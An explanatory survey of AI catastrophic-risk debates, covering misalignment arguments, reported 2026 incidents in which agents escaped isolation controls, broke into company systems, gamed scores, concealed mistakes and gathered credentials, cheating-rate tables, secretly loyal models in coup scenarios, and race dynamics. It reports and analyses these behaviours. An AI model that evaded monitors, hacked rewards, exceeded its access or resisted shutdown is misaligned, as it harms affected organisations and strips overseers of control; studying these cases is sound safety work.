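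Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, with regulation covering the cases where self-interest isn't enough. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in the field. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media companies had less reason to be careful, and that regulators were slow to act, because proving that a recommendation algorithm damaged a society is harder than blaming a carmaker for a crash. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They leave out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis.

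#### Misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A criminal might ask a chatbot for a persuasive email to a company's staff. The same email could be honest marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, and the model has no information to distinguish the two. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on attempts to buy the materials for a weapon.

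They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation today will reveal whether one is coming.

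Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the best-known story of misalignment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Before anyone gave a system that much responsibility, it would have to do well at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips soon stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A harder case is a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to act otherwise. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

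If all this is right, the most important risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor list bias, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, loss of trust and the decline of the free press, among others. They compare these with the harsh working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. They think such harms are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious. The list closely resembles researchers' worries in the UCL survey.

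### Resilience or restriction

The two views lead to different policies, and some policies that reduce one danger increase the other. Concentrating advanced AI in a few closely supervised companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those companies great power. Making models openly available spreads that power but could release a system that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this conflict and favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

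They developed the idea in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another essay for the Knight Institute. It argues mainly against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that openly available models are at most months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly unless governments went much further, for instance by licensing each new model or banning open ones.

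Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for resilience comes mostly from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the advantage because they had better access to their own systems and could repair the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for similar work in places with weak defences, such as schools, hospitals and power grids. They suggest guarding against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

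They concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. They also concede that governments, particularly the US federal government, have done little of the work that resilience requires. They describe what a competent state could do, which is less reassuring than a forecast that states will do it.

### Where ordinary safeguards could fail

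Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to expect company heads to leave most big decisions to AI. Such reliance would also affect human control. Executives who routinely follow a system's advice because it is usually better than their own judgment may keep the formal right to overrule it but lose the ability to tell when they should.

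The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but not the conclusion about safety. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI is not normal, because it gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and these could make it dangerous in many fields in quick succession. Resilience is harder to build against a threat that nobody has identified yet.

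A forecast of the most likely future cannot settle which risk deserves priority. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. A researcher could agree that AI will probably be a normal technology and still put misalignment first, because a small chance of extinction may matter more than near-certain harms that societies can recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor call the misalignment risk speculative, but the 2% chance of an asteroid strike was speculative in the same sense and still justified a closer look. They would support a closer look at misalignment, since they want research to reduce the uncertainty, and they add that stronger infrastructure and better computer security would also help against a misaligned system.

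Safety in their historical examples (factories, mines, steamboats and aircraft) improved largely because people learned from fatal accidents. But this works only if society survives the failures. Society could learn this way from a faulty refund agent and probably from a failed hospital system, but not from a takeover that nobody could reverse.

The risk therefore depends largely on whether testing would expose a dangerous system before it had much power. The paperclip robot fails its early tests because it is clumsy, but a system that behaved well only to gain responsibility, as in Christiano's scenario, would pass them. Slow adoption might not help much either if the developer relied on the system first, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research before the rest of the economy adopts it.

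Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is wrong, a system might be able to persuade its supervisors to remove the limits that were keeping it safe.

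## Why do some researchers put misaligned AI first?

Researchers who put misaligned AI first expect ordinary safeguards to fail once AI systems are more capable than the people supervising them. They argue that developers cannot reliably choose or check the goals that training produces, and that a system with almost any unintended goal would have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. In 2026 AI agents cheated on tests, hid mistakes and broke into another company's computers. These incidents support parts of the argument, but none shows a system waiting until it could take control.

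The argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards behaviour, so a system that behaves well may still have goals its developers did not intend.
2. The most capable systems will pursue aims over long periods.
3. Most long-term aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down.
4. A system that understands its own training will behave well for as long as that serves its aims.
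5. Systems that are much more capable than people can take control and keep it.

The conclusion needs all five steps, so a critic has to refute only one. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead asks how humanity might survive, and finds four main ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper argues that each way faces serious difficulties, and that people who dismiss the danger are usually relying on one of them without defending it. However, it considers a period of a few thousand years, which gives every safeguard far longer to fail than most forecasts do.

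### Training rewards behaviour, not goals

Developers train an AI system partly by having it attempt tasks, scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose one customer-service system aims to help customers and another aims to please whoever grades its answers. If both give the same answers, they get the same score, and training does not favour the first over the second.

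In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano applied this reasoning to systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Training might produce influence-seekers more often than systems with the goal their developers intended, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. Christiano also saw a reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually, and the system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if those goals were still slightly wrong, making the system a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as correcting them. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but did not know how often.

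This step fails if training reliably produces the intended goals, or goals close enough to be safe. Alex Turner, one of the two interviewees who rejected the takeover story in 2023–24, argued that AI systems have not turned out to be "literal genies" that always misread a request. Someone who asks a chatbot how to spend less on a wedding is not told to cancel it. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they are good at interpreting what people mean, which may make it easier to train them to have the intended goals.

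Defenders of the argument reply that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Yudkowsky worries less about an AI that follows a badly worded instruction too faithfully than about one that ends up with some arbitrary goal. Recent tests show that understanding a rule is not enough to make a model follow it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how often models cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. No model had specific instructions to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Turner's point is a good answer to stories about machines that misunderstand their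 instructions, but it does not address the worry about motives.

### Long-term aims and the usefulness of power

Some researchers expect AI to remain a set of tools without drives of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a controllable technology is close to this. People want to survive and gain status partly because those desires helped their ancestors reproduce, but software has no such evolutionary history. A company that sells accounting software also has no reason to give it ambitions, and power is of little use to a system that answers one question and then stops.

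The main reply is that customers will pay for agents that can run a project for weeks and overcome obstacles. Such an agent would not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to stay on.

Bostrom generalised this idea in *Superintelligence* and called it instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, and gaining money, computing power and new abilities. A system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of making paperclips could both benefit from a larger data centre. Cappelen and his colleagues expect conflict because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI, which gives an AI with other goals a reason to resist.

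Instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to a system, but not that the system would seek it. Most people could achieve more of their aims with a billion dollars, but most don't rob banks. They may think robbery is wrong, expect to be caught or not find it worth the trouble. An AI system might also leave power alone if its goals included respecting human decisions, or if it cared only about finishing its current task. The argument that long-term aims lead to power-seeking therefore fails if developers can build agents that work on long projects while staying within limits. Developers have a strong commercial reason to try, since few customers want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

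Giving an AI agent a short task is only a partial protection. Stealing a password might still help the agent finish a task due this evening, even though it would gain nothing from taking over the world next year.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

If a system with unintended goals misbehaves while it is weak, its developers will retrain it or switch it off. A system that understood this could behave well until its developers could no longer stop it, and then pursue its own goals. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

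Christiano argued that trying to select trustworthy systems could make this worse. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. He compared the people and programs that watch for such behaviour to an immune system, and argued that they can suppress it only while they can outthink the systems they watch. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to do much of the watching, and they may be seeking influence too.

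For this scenario to happen, the system must keep the same goal while training continues to change it, recognise when misbehaviour would be punished, and make few mistakes. The scenario fails if systems that are worse at deception come first and are caught, or if developers learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings. Christiano expected some early failures and thought people would understand the general danger, but he worried that developers might fix small failures so well that no medium-sized failure would ever prompt a stronger response.

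*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises work by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research on scheming, meaning hidden misalignment. In controlled tests, leading models from several developers behaved in ways consistent with scheming. OpenAI then trained some models to read and reason about a set of safety principles before acting, which reduced covert actions about thirtyfold. OpenAI said it had no evidence that models already in use would suddenly switch to harmful scheming. The reduction is encouraging, but the tests could count only the covert actions that researchers recognised.

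### Takeover by one system or by many

In the scenario associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single system suddenly pulls so far ahead that no government or rival system can stop it. The takeover might begin inside the laboratory that built the system, before the rest of the world has used it. This version would not happen if competitors kept pace, as Hanson expected, or if progress were slow enough for people to notice the danger and respond.

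Christiano thought failure would probably look different. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, many influence-seeking systems already do useful work in companies, police forces and armies. People come to depend on them so heavily that society could not recover if many of them failed together. At that point, each system has more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse. A few systems stop doing their jobs, the disruption pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, and the failures spread. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

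Many AI systems could take over without a sudden leap in ability or a shared plan, but they would have to fail at about the same time. A failure may stay local if models from different companies have different faults, or if hospitals and armies can still operate without them. Christiano acknowledged that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be right. He also thought that in a fast enough takeoff, events would look more like the one-system scenario, with the same problems arising inside a laboratory.

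Both versions assume that greater ability can be turned into control. Critics can reasonably object that intelligence does not supply factories, soldiers or electricity, and that people would fight back. Defenders answer that people may already have put a system in charge of such things. For this reason, Nora Belrose, who considered a takeover very unlikely, thought that if one happened, a military AI would probably be responsible. Cappelen and his colleagues add that systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

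### What AI agents did in 2026

The most serious published case took place in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model did most of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research independently investigated the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the incident involved about 1,200 agents.

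OpenAI identified four contributing kinds of misalignment. The agents cheated to get a higher score (reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents stopped working on their own task and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts, although the agents' original goal was only to pass a test.

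Some agents concluded that the activity was unethical and refused to join in, while others got in each other's way. Many already had the correct answers but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. They spent several days breaking into another company's systems without improving their scores.

OpenAI then began to publish other cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes reports from September 2026 in which models tried to conceal mistakes, fabricated data and acted without permission during training or evaluation. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers four cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them "critical", but did not discover them until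 months after they happened. These lists cannot show how common such behaviour is, because they leave out the tasks that went well and the cases that nobody noticed.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources. In 25 of them an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also judged that an agent running outside its developer's control would have been far from able to survive a determined effort to shut it down. At least for the agents METR studied, their abilities are not yet enough to give them lasting control.

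#### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often different companies' agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

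| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is considerable (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but it is much too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Capable AI therefore does not inevitably cheat this much. The two OpenAI models are among the most advanced in the test and cheated least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Claude Opus 5.

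Some of this behaviour could be carelessness. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. A hurried employee might do the same without having any hidden goal. But a low rate is less comforting at a large scale, since an agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million real tasks would cheat 8,000 times. The real rate could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

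#### Whether cheating spreads

Christiano's scenario depends on many systems failing together, so it matters whether agents influence one another. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did.

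An agent that copies an accepted cheat may have inferred that the person setting the task does not mind cheating. This explanation fits two of Vaid's other results less well. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". And when agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The experiments show that bad behaviour can spread among agents without a common plan, but not that the agents wanted influence.

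### Early misalignment or fixable error?

People who see these cases as fixable errors point out that OpenAI could trace the July incident to specific conditions. It had given agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up, its training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and it had not applied its usual safeguards. In a similar test OpenAI ran later with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A behaviour that mostly disappears when the instructions change does not look much like the stable, long-term aim that the takeover argument requires.

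Another case, from July, supports the same reading. OpenAI had withdrawn an internal model after it exceeded its instructions. Before restoring the model, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this somewhat hindered its own research.

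Mowshowitz was less reassured. He thinks learning from failures works if developers use each one to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching the latest symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong post about the July incident, similarly argues that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly prosaic when it is not.

Researchers who see early misalignment think the separate faults have a common source. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls it "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. The paper describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking, and acknowledges that its analysis of how this could disempower humans is speculative. A fitness-seeking system would do what its supervisors wanted while their approval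 determined its score. If it could control the score directly, it would no longer need their approval, even if it didn't hate people or have a strange goal such as making paperclips.

Some research suggests that cheating can lead to more general misalignment. Faisal cites an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reflects this kind of worry. AISI adds that cheating could do more harm even if it didn't become more frequent, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

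Falling rates of cheating do not settle the disagreement, because training that penalises cheating could make a system more honest or could teach it to avoid only the kinds of cheating that its developers can detect. Either would improve its score on a test like Gray Swan's. Stronger evidence would come from testing the system in situations it was not trained for, or from methods that reveal its motives without relying on its behaviour.

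OpenAI does not fit neatly on either side. It responded to the July incident with engineering fixes, but it also called the incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In September it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

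## Why do others put deliberate human use of AI first?

Researchers who put deliberate human use first argue that AI could cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what someone tells it to do. One argument is that AI will give many more people the skill to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. The other is that AI will let a leader or a company seize power without the thousands of helpers that such attempts have always needed. Surveys often group both under "misuse", although the first is a reason to restrict access to powerful AI and the second is a reason to share it.

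### More people able to cause mass harm

Very few people want to kill millions of others, and very few know how. The small overlap between these two groups is part of what keeps humanity safe. As an invented example, suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and that 10,000 people have the skill to make one. If skill and motive are unrelated, the chance that anybody has both is about one in a thousand. If AI gave the same skill to 100 million people, about ten of them would also have the motive.

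In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models could make biological weapons easier to develop, especially for people with little or no scientific training (Fortune, 2025).

The largest laboratory test of whether AI helps novices do the work needed to make a virus found little effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

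AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. It is therefore more likely that AI gave some help than none, but a very large effect is unlikely for those models and users.

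The models often gave wrong technical details, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people who had AI grew less convinced that it was useful, while people who didn't have it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the trial easier in that respect than a real attack. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

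#### What developers say about newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, distinguishes between help with known chemical or biological weapons and help with new ones. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help with making known weapons to someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The company is not certain that the model can do this, and describes the classification as cautious. With filters, access controls and other protections in place, it rates the remaining risk of catastrophe as "low, but still not negligible".

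Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, partly because it has few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. The model may be close to that level, though. In June Anthropic had said that the same conclusion was much less clear for an earlier model, Mythos 5, than for the models before it, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human experts.

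In one of those tests, teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In other tests, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others kept them in their work. Together with the novice trial, this suggests that AI currently helps people with some training more than it helps complete beginners. The number of people capable of an attack could still grow considerably, since there are far more biology graduates than weapons specialists.

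A computer attacker needs no laboratory, so practical skill is less of a barrier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections and trained it to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

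### Fewer people needed to seize power

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the country by force. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, so a leader would no longer need their consent. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders at the 2026 Summit wanted extra work on this danger more than on any other.

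The simplest route is for a head of state to replace people with AI systems openly loyal to that one person. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation. A government could automate its tax office to save money and its border patrols to save lives, without having to announce that the new systems would obey illegal orders.

Another route to a coup uses secretly loyal AI systems. The head of an AI company might have a model trained to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. If the model passed its security tests and an army bought it to run military robots, the robots could later turn on the government. A secretly loyal system that helps build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

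Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a company executive or a senior official might give only a few people access to the most capable model, perhaps in the name of security. Those people could have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers working for them, while courts, journalists and rival politicians had only weaker systems. This would be more dangerous the further the leading project was ahead of its competitors.

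The argument is a forecast about AI that can replace most of a state's staff, which today's systems cannot do. It also assumes that the people being replaced, and others who might object, will not act in time. Soldiers and officials would keep their power to refuse until the replacement was well advanced, so they would have a chance to stop it if they recognised what was happening.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Nora Belrose worried about this more than about an AI takeover, putting the probabilities at around 5% and 1% respectively. Belrose expected AI to create a great deal of wealth, but thought that whether the poorest people received any of it would depend on politics.

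Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that such inequality might last. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, poor people can no longer get rich by working or starting a business. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. A family that starts with a thousand times its neighbour's wealth will still have a thousand times as much a century later. This can happen without anyone planning it, so Belrose's 5% probably includes some structural risk as well as deliberate efforts by elites to entrench themselves.

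### Why alignment would not be enough

If researchers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their operators intend, those systems would serve whoever commanded them, including a terrorist or a president who planned to cancel an election. That reliability could even make a coup more practical, since a sensible plotter would not trust an army of machines that might disobey.

Developers therefore also train models to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from following instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to cooperate with misuse and accept claims of authorisation it could not check.

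A model's refusals mainly defend against outsiders, because someone who controls its training can remove them. The person who ordered a secretly loyal system would consider it perfectly aligned, but to everyone else it would behave much like the misaligned systems that Christiano and Bostrom described, cooperating until it had an opportunity to act. Tests that look for hidden goals could help against both kinds of system.

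People attempting an AI-enabled coup would have to give their AI systems enormous power, and they could not rely on large numbers of human staff to supervise those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they might keep the power for themselves. Someone who worries mostly about misalignment therefore has a reason to support safeguards against human takeover.

### Who should have access?

The two arguments conflict most directly over open models. Releasing a very capable model for anyone to download is reckless if the main danger is terrorism, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. But an open release is one of the best protections if the main danger is a monopoly on power. Belrose supported open models for this reason, and preferred a world where everyone can have their own AI to one where elites control it.

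Anthropic restricts who can use some of its model's most powerful abilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is a reasonable precaution against terrorists, but it lets a private company decide who may use those abilities, and it does not stop the company's own leaders from misusing them.

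Restrictions also hinder legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend something between secrecy and open release. They want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. For example, a parliament's investigators might get the same model as the president's staff without anyone publishing its weights. This would make it harder for one group to get exclusive access, and it would not give terrorists a copy. It would not satisfy people who distrust all the institutions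 given access.

Surveillance creates a similar conflict. Martin notes in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that governments may need more surveillance to stop terrorists with dangerous AI, but could then extend it to other purposes until it supported a totalitarian state.

### Could society cope?

Critics point out that AI also helps defenders, which is central to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, held between April and July 2026. The results only partly support this objection. On computer security, 81% thought all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve, but 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers. On biological and chemical weapons, 52% thought AI favoured attackers and only 12% thought defence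 would keep pace. Biological attacks are plausibly harder to defend against because a company can sometimes repair software within hours, whereas making a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes months.

The respondents disagreed about how much AI-designed pathogens matter. Some insisted that producing and spreading a pathogen remains the bottleneck, which fits the results of the novice trial. They also disagreed about whether the main threat comes from small groups or states. Most respondents (72%) ranked "adversarial misuse" among the top three threats from AI, but the question was about US national security, so the result doesn't show how they would rank existential risks.

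Another objection is that national security agencies will probably handle such threats, as one Summit respondent said of bioterrorism. This is a weak reply to the coup argument, because the head of one of those agencies might be the person seizing power. Courts and parliaments are better placed to resist, but they depend on officials and police to carry out their decisions.

A misuse catastrophe might also not be existential. Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including war, and rates several scenarios by rough personal judgment. Martin rates war as the biggest threat. Scenarios in which misinformation or unemployment weakens society seem likely, but they have no obvious path to existential catastrophe unless very destructive weapons spread widely. Martin considers worldwide totalitarianism severe but unlikely, and expects a modest rise in authoritarianism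 instead. A researcher who counts only existential catastrophes could therefore put misalignment first while thinking a terrible attack is much more likely.

Those who fear AI-enabled human takeover can argue that AI would make tyranny last longer. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power defeated them. An AI army might never change sides, and AI officials could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. Foreign powers are a harder problem for this argument because they would have AI too. A coup in one country would become an existential catastrophe only if that country came to dominate the others or if coups happened nearly everywhere.

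## Why do others put competition and gradual loss of control first?

Some researchers think a catastrophe could happen even if nobody plots a coup and no AI system has unintended goals. Rival developers and states might cut back on safety because any delay would let a rival take the lead. Or people might slowly lose influence over companies and governments that no longer need their work, taxes or consent. Few surveys list these structural risks as an answer, so it is hard to tell how many researchers put them first. AI companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that competition does limit how far they will slow down, though they have not raced regardless of the risks. Gradual loss of control is more speculative, and critics argue that it would leave a few people in charge rather than nobody.

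### Why rivals rush

Suppose two equally able AI developers can each work cautiously or rush. In this invented example, a developer gets 10 points for being ahead, 5 for being level and 0 for being behind. Each developer that rushes also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, which lowers both scores by 3 points. If only one rushes, it gets 10 − 3 = 7 and its cautious rival gets 0 − 3 = −3. If both rush, neither gets ahead and the added risk doubles, so each gets 5 − 6 = −1. The first number in each cell is developer A's result.

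| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, −3 | −1, −1 |

Both developers prefer mutual caution to a mutual rush. But A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B is cautious, and −1 instead of −3 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious does not solve it, because a developer that fully trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

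Verification changes the result if each side can respond to what it finds. Suppose both agree to be cautious, and each will start rushing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats gets 7 points if it goes undetected, but −1 if its rival notices in time and both sides rush. If the chance of detection is 25%, cheating is worth 5 points on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Above 25%, keeping the agreement is worth more. A bigger prize requires better inspection. If being ahead were worth 20 points and being level were worth 10, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 54%.

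The outcome also depends on how dangerous each developer thinks rushing is. Rushing improves a developer's position by 5 points, so a developer that counted the added risk as a loss of 6 points would hold back even if its rival didn't. A rival that counted it as a loss of 1 point would then take the lead, so competition can leave the most advanced AI with the developer least worried about the risk.

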